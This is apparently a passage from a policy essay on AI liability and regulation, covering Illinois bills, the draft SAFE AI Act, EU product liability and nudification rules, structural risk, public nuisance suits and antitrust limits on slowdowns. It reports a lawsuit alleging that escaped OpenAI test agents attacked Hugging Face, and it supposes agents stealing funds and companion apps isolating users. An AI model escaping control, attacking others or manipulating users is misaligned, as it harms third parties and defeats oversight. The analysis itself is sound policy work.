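The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, proposed a broader shield. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model's assessments. It could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or to evaluations by a federal agency.

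The bill's definition of critical harm is close to the one in New York's original act and starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It includes crimes by a model acting on its own, so the shield covers malfunction as well as misuse. The lower limit is strange because a developer whose negligence contributed to 99 serious injuries could be liable under ordinary law, but could owe nothing to anyone if there were one more.

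OpenAI backed the bill. Its spokeswoman said that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). OpenAI's witness also argued for a federal framework to replace inconsistent state rules. A single catastrophe might produce claims larger than any developer could pay, so beyond some point liability would bankrupt companies without compensating more victims. That is a reason to cap liability or make insurance compulsory, but it does not explain why a negligent developer should pay nothing.

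Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who also criticized it. Anat Lior said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

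The duty to publish and follow a protocol reduces the temptation to skip testing, since a developer that didn't run its promised tests would lose the liability shield. But each developer would write its own protocol, and the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests that the protocol must describe.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require safety plans and incident reports, and would forbid large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Unusually, it defines a "child safety risk" as the risk that a chatbot will behave towards a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe distress if a human did it. This definition depends on the chatbot's conduct, regardless of whether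 the child broke the rules. Munis reports that developers would be liable for such harm.

Another proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3368*, would stop a chatbot's owner from using terms of service to disclaim liability when harmful information leads to bodily injury to the user or someone else.

Neither of the main rival bills passed in the spring session. SB 3444 returned to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 was still in the Senate a week earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). On 6 July the governor instead signed SB 315, which Dougherty (2026), in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, describes as modelled on the California and New York laws about safety frameworks and incident reports. The privacy association IAPP reports that both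 companies supported SB 315, which suggests they found it much easier to agree on disclosure than on liability.

### Liability for unintended actions

The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, focuses on malfunctions. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The proposal is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so Congress is a long way from enacting it.

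Making the developer pay is attractive when an AI agent steals from a stranger's bank account after its user asked only for money. The user did not choose the crime, and the victim had no dealings with the developer. Liability gives the developer a reason to prevent such behaviour and spares the victim from having to argue about whose intentions mattered.

As Transformer describes it, the rule has two gaps. The woman in the wellness case is a user, so she may not count as a third party. And if a companion app isolates its users as its developer planned, the app's actions are intended, so the rule would not cover them. A country that combined Ball's safe harbour with this rule would protect certified developers from claims over misuse and make them pay third parties for malfunctions. Its tort law would then divide harms into misuse and accident, and would still have no separate rule for harm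 from intended operation.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union applies one standard, whether the product was defective, to all three kinds of harm. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims do not have to prove negligence. The manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or certain damage to property or data.

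A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the directive's introduction, includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as predictable behaviour by children. A company that forbids a use can still be liable if it should have expected that use. Manufacturers also cannot exclude their liability by contract, so the wellness company's terms would not protect it.

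Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributes to damage owes the victim full compensation even if someone else's act also contributed, though it can owe less if the victim was at fault. If a defective chatbot helped a gunman in the EU, the gunman's guilt would not reduce what the company owed the injured. A court would first have to find a defect, and the directive's introduction excludes mere information from what counts as a product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's advice is part of the software or just information, much as American lawyers argue over design and speech.

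The directive is also less strict than it sounds, because a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That exception would help with a failure nobody had seen before, but not with refusals that weaken in long conversations, which the wellness company had found in its own tests. To help victims who cannot see inside the software, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

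| Proposal or law | A user's misuse | Malfunction | Intended operation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's safe harbour | Protects certified developers from tort claims | Leaves ordinary law in place | Leaves ordinary law in place | Proposal |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Frees developers from liability for critical harms unless they acted intentionally or recklessly | Same | Same, in the rare case that it causes a critical harm | Not enacted |
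| SAFE AI Act draft | No special rule reported | Makes developers liable to third parties | No special rule reported | Discussion draft |
| EU directive | Manufacturer liable for a defect, including one that foreseeable misuse exposes | Manufacturer liable for a defect | Manufacturer liable if the design is unacceptably unsafe | Applies from 9 December |

### Objections to making developers pay

A developer that fears lawsuits may become too cautious. Suppose the $200,000 safeguard in the example also blocks honest requests worth $300,000 to the people making them. The safeguard then costs society $500,000 to prevent $400,000 of expected harm, but under strict liability it still saves the developer money unless annoyed customers leave. A court applying negligence could count the honest users' losses and excuse the developer for leaving the safeguard out. But a jury may give those losses too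 little weight, because only the injured person is in the courtroom. If OpenAI lost the Joshi case on the broadest grounds, ChatGPT might refuse to discuss shootings with a student who is frightened of one, or report the conversation to the police.

Liability can also keep useful products off the market. Suppose the developer expects to earn $250,000 from its chatbot before paying for the safeguard or any damages. Under negligence, it buys the safeguard and keeps $50,000. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $100,000 in damages and so lose $50,000, so it does not launch. If users would have gained $150,000 more from the chatbot than they paid for it, society is $100,000 worse off without it. This is a good argument against strict liability for products whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer, but a weak one against negligence, which lets a careful developer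 launch. If users would have gained little beyond what they paid, society is better off because strict liability kept the chatbot off the market.

A moral objection is that guilty users should answer for what they did. A man who plans a murder has done something far worse than a company that failed to notice, and a verdict that makes the company pay all the damages can seem to ignore his guilt. Some people would therefore prefer each party to pay only in proportion to its fault. In the example, though, the user has only $50,000, so the victims would not receive most of his share, and if that share were above 60%, the developer would lose its reason to buy the safeguard.

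Criminal courts can deal with the user's guilt separately, and a company's payment to the victim's family does not shorten his prison sentence. The objection is stronger when the user himself seeks compensation. A swindler who loses money in a fraud that a chatbot helped him plan should not recover it from the developer, and ordinary comparative fault rules already let a court refuse his claim.

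## The structural critique and the rules that follow from it

In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Governments then aim their policies at that step, for instance by punishing the culprit or writing ethical guidelines for engineers, and miss chances to intervene earlier. A court deciding a liability claim has a similarly narrow focus, because it starts from one injury and asks who should pay for it. It can hold a company responsible for a careless launch, but it rarely asks why every company in the market was launching early.

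In the wellness case, a policy aimed at the last step would address the woman's story or the chatbot's failure to refuse, but not the fear of losing subscribers that led the managers to launch without a cap.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the outbreak of the First World War, which Europe's railways helped to cause on one prominent interpretation. Train timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, and one that waited risked being invaded before it was ready. Even governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves had reason to mobilise early, which alarmed their neighbours. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how a technology could cause harm in this way but is weaker evidence that one did.

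The two researchers suggest telling the perspectives apart by imagining a change in the behaviour of one person or organisation. Someone thinking about misuse imagines a criminal with different motives or no access to the technology. Someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. Either change could greatly reduce the chance of harm. Someone taking a structural perspective assumes that in many situations changing one person or organisation's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. The researchers suggest that it may be more useful to ask how an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

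AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI can change people's incentives, as it might in nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis. The war that followed might involve no AI systems, so an investigator looking for misuse or a malfunction would find neither. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list less dramatic examples, such as markets that become monopolies because AI favours large firms.

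In the other direction, existing pressures affect how people build and use AI. For example, they trace Uber's fatal crash in Tempe partly to engineers' fear of looking worse than competitors. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought America would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and pulled ahead by "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons could fail. More research on reliability would help, but a general who expects to lose without autonomous weapons may use unreliable ones anyway.

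### How much difference one careful company makes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test doesn't specify how much the risk would have to fall before it stopped being structural. Suppose that each company developing powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster this year, independently of the others.

| Number of companies | Chance of at least one disaster | If one company becomes perfectly safe | If every company halves its own risk |
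|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% | 64% |

A risk can be more or less structural, depending on how many companies are taking it. If there are only two, reforming one nearly halves the danger, so the risk is hardly structural. The risk is more structural with 20 companies, because reforming one barely reduces the danger, even though each is no more careless than the original two.

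The table assumes that the other companies don't change their behavior. In practice, customers might leave the careful company for a faster rival, which would shrink the benefit. Its rivals might also copy it, which would increase the benefit.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is betting on the second possibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a test that changes one company and holds the rest fixed will underestimate what that company can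 do.

Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and the theory suits his company, Anthropic, because it gives a safety-minded developer a reason to stay at the front of the race. He admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds everyone up.

A recent decision by Anthropic gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated from a model that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe would predict, though imitation by other companies could make it larger. Amodei now wants legislation that sets the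 pace for the whole industry.

### Whether structural risk is a separate category

Writers who took up the idea soon disagreed about what counts as a structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a perspective. Any risk, including those usually called accidents or misuse, can be examined for incentives that push even competent and well-meaning people towards harm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much the incentives matter to a particular risk.

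The post describes two groups of risks that the structural perspective helps to identify. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers under pressure to publish may release a language model that other people use for misinformation. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks, such as better missile tracking making nuclear war more likely. Some cases in each group also involve malice or incompetence.

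This use of "structural" differs from the test of whether changing one party's behaviour would have prevented the harm. Uber's crash had structural causes, since competition influenced the engineers. But Uber could have prevented it by leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, so by the test it was not a structural risk. A company that says "the market made us do it" may be right about what caused a harm and still have been able to prevent it.

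Krueger blurs the same distinction. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, he writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He then recommends the *Clarifications* post as a good primer, although it warns against claims about proportions unless the writer first defines a category. He probably means that competitive pressure would contribute to most disasters, which is a reasonable claim.

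The post's author later decided that talking about perspectives and categories mostly added confusion. The author now prefers to say that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of the three. Someone could call a harm misuse if it came mostly from malintent, an accident if mostly from incompetence, and structural if mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

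This improves on two labels because nobody has to choose one cause and drop the others. In the wellness case, an investigator would examine the cost of capping conversations as well as the weak refusals. But "incompetence" doesn't describe managers who read the test results and went ahead, and they weren't malicious either. Listing their incentives doesn't record what they knew. A reply to the post recommended legal categories that do record it, such as recklessness and negligence.

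By contrast, Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised in 2025) develops a fuller theory. It draws on research on complex systems to add harmful feedback loops to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. Companion apps could produce such a loop if competition led companies to prolong conversations, longer conversations made users lonelier, and lonelier users wanted companions more. Kilian proposes studying such dynamics with scenarios and simulations. These can show that a loop is possible, but finding out whether this one exists would require data on actual users.

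*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, applies structural thinking to loss of human control. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or trying to seize power, and better engineering of individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. The argument depends on a forecast that AI will replace people very widely and that voters and lawmakers will fail to react while they still have power.

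### Objections to the structural view

Shah worried that the term "structural" excuses companies even more than "accident" does. To him, it suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". A company accused of cutting its safety tests would probably prefer an explanation based on competitive dynamics to a comparison with Boeing.

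Krueger agreed that this was a good point and could see a case for avoiding the word when trying to persuade people. But he thought that blaming carelessness leads people to think developers simply need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. If a regulator dismisses the wellness company's managers and leaves the market as it is, their successors will still know that a cap would lose subscribers.

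Both men can be right, because an incentive can explain a decision without excusing it. How much an incentive excuses depends partly on its size. If the company would have lost 1% of its subscribers by adopting a cap, competition is a poor excuse. If a cap would have forced the company to close, the managers had a harder choice, although they could still have decided not to launch. A company also loses most of this excuse if it lobbied against a rule that would have put the same cap on its rivals.

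The vague boundaries of "structural risk" are a more practical problem, since a legislature could hardly punish it when specialists disagree about what it covers. But a law can change incentives without defining the term. A law against dumping chemicals in rivers changes what every factory owner finds profitable, and AI laws can work the same way.

The objection that regulators have few ways to change the structure is harder to answer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that domestic regulators often lack money and expertise, and that no authority stands above competing countries. An international norm, they write, needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring, and the political means to punish violations. Better engineering does not remove the need for such a norm. As David Johnston pointed out in a reply to Krueger, solving the alignment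 problem would seem to deal with accidents but leave structural risk in place, since a company under pressure from its rivals could use a perfectly obedient model to do whatever helps it compete.

Lawmakers and prosecutors have nevertheless begun to use rules that do not depend on what the user intended. These rules apply at very different points in the chain of causes.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

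The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system. The ban depends on whether the person in the picture gave explicit consent, regardless of whether somebody made it out of malice or as a joke.

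According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to companies that sell a system for the purpose of making these images or sell one without reasonable measures to prevent them. It also applies to deployers.

The rule about purpose addresses harm that occurs when an app works as intended, since nudify apps exist to make these images. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, said the apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women.

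The rule about safety measures affects makers of general image generators, who could otherwise point to terms of use that forbid such pictures. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. After the Grok scandal, a company would find it hard to argue that it had never thought of the danger.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a school or the criminal law would normally deal with a schoolboy who uses a nudify app. The ban therefore starts with the app's supplier. Because it applies to every supplier selling in the EU, a company that adds safeguards shouldn't lose European customers to a lawful competitor that hasn't.

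But unlawful competitors may be the main problem. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members' names linked to deepfake pornography. Of these members, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The 50 include members who appeared only in leftover search results or forum requests. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online.

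Another 22 members appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudify app beside a politician's portrait, biography or social media accounts. A gateway site may not generate any images itself, which is presumably why the researchers want regulators to apply the ban to these sites too. They also want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that people also use general software, such as face-swapping apps, to make sexual deepfakes.

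The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That could deter a large company, but most of the harm that Shultz and colleagues describe comes from small sites, many of them offshore, whose owners may never pay. The researchers would therefore extend duties to the app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain name registrars that these sites rely on. A site can move to another country fairly easily, but customers still need to be able to find it and pay.

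Months before the ban began, it was also unclear who would enforce it. A national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how to divide enforcement between national authorities and its AI Office (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

### Suing OpenAI as a public nuisance

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole community is entitled to, such as a passable road or clean water. A government can sue to have the nuisance stopped or cleaned up, and usually doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant harm.

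California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face that July (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

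Bonta rejects the idea that the attack by OpenAI's agents was an accident, though most people would call it one because OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack anyone. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also writes that the escaped agents were "misusing third parties' resources", which attributes the misuse to the agents rather than to a person.

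He traces the attack to an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, so his account begins well before the last step in the causal chain. He has yet to prove any of this. If he does, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, even if nobody was injured.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53, California's reporting law, counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so the company may not have had to report most of these events as losses of control. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

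Florida had made a similar claim in June, when its Attorney General asked a court to abate "a dangerous public nuisance" and to hold Sam Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims in the suit, including negligence and strict liability. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa, one of the eight states that sued in October, brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

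American courts disagree about how far nuisance law should extend to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to pay towards removing it. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control its product after selling it, and partly because the court thought a broader rule would make companies liable for almost anything.

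The Oklahoma court's point about control would help OpenAI less in California, because the company was running the agents itself when they escaped. It would help more against Florida's complaints about what customers did after talking to ChatGPT. But even there, OpenAI runs the chatbot on its own computers and can change it overnight, which a drug company can't do with pills it has already sold.

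A victory for Bonta would directly change only OpenAI's behaviour. Other developers might tighten their testing for fear of being sued next, but they could also reasonably conclude that they are safe as long as their agents don't get caught. And if OpenAI's culture is partly a response to its rivals, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would suspect, a court order against OpenAI would not directly change what those rivals do.

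### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, even if no particular harm has occurred. They must do this every year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which include illegal content and harm to elections, children and users' mental well-being. A platform has to consider how its service is designed, how it functions and how people use it, so it can't comply by looking only for malicious users.

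The law has already been used against a product that worked as intended. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission feared that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children, and opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risk before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and made a binding commitment that August not to bring them back to the EU. The Commission did not have to show that a child was already addicted, or that anyone had misused or broken the app.

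An AI companion that rewarded people for long conversations could raise much the same concern, but the law would probably not cover it. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the act governs platforms and search engines. It can therefore deal with Grok inside X, which the Commission is investigating, but not with a separate nudify app. Shultz and colleagues similarly complain that the strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites.

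This limit is defensible because a design that isolates one user in a thousand affects far more people on a large platform, and a small firm may not be able to afford yearly assessments and audits. But it means a harmful design can survive on smaller services. Companies also write the first draft of their own assessments, so a company that earns its income from attention has to judge whether it holds users' attention for too long. Auditors and the Commission can challenge its conclusions, but they depend heavily on the company's data.

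The act changes what a large platform has to consider before it launches something, but platforms still earn more when people stay longer.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act would go beyond liability and let a regulator intervene in the race between developers. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

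The structural part is a power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a draft that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could also limit what goes into developing a model and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

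These limits would apply before anyone knew whether the next danger was a terrorist with a capable model or a model acting on its own. A developer that slows down voluntarily, as Anthropic did, gives its competitors time to catch up, but if every American developer had to slow down, none would lose ground to the others. The last two columns of the table show this difference in the example with 20 companies.

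Two competing bills would do less to slow the race. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing each advanced model, but it would not limit how soon the next one could be released. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE draft would meet some of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions for an effective norm more easily than others. Evaluators working inside the companies could monitor developers, and fines could punish violations. Defining a violation would be much harder, because no agreed unit measures a model's capability, and a model can improve quickly at hacking while hardly changing at law. Regulators can measure inputs such as computing power more easily, but a developer that finds a better training method gets a more capable model from the same number of chips.

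Critics can also object that slower progress delays new medicines and better defences against cyberattacks. The strength of that objection depends on how much the extra months improve safety. The delay could be very valuable if developers spent it testing models and fixing weaknesses, but the public would gain little if they spent it preparing to go faster as soon as the limit allowed.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately. The limits also wouldn't stop an app from making people dependent on a two-year-old model, because that harm comes from how the app makes money and doesn't require greater capability.

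### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies could agree to slow AI development together without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to hold back a product usually run a serious risk of violating it. The structural argument for coordination is that each company is afraid to slow down alone. Antitrust law treats that fear as beneficial because it normally gives customers better products at lower prices.

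The Supreme Court has rejected a version of the safety argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could make that exception. A narrow agreement among AI developers on testing is probably different from a ban on price competition, but an agreement to delay new models would be much harder to distinguish.

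Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

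The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. Several executives can each favour a slowdown without agreeing with one another to slow down, and companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that would restrict competition. But the suit could still discourage the private conversations companies would need to work out the details, since any record of those would be far better evidence of an agreement.

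A waiver would carry its own danger, because companies that can lawfully discuss when to release models can also discuss prices, or agree on safety standards that only the largest of them can afford. The public would struggle to tell whether companies had delayed a release for safety or to keep selling an old model. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share information about dangerous failures, but probably not for a joint pause. Even a full waiver would only permit a pause, so a company could refuse to join and take the others' customers.

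A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid both problems, because the companies would have nothing to agree on and no way to opt out, but it would apply only within one country. Amodei's plan is for the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes an incident hotline that the White House has set up between the two countries. A hotline lets one government warn another about an escaped model, but it gives neither a reason to slow down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a more hopeful precedent, the Montreal Protocol, which is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so that a country could not take over the market by refusing to join.
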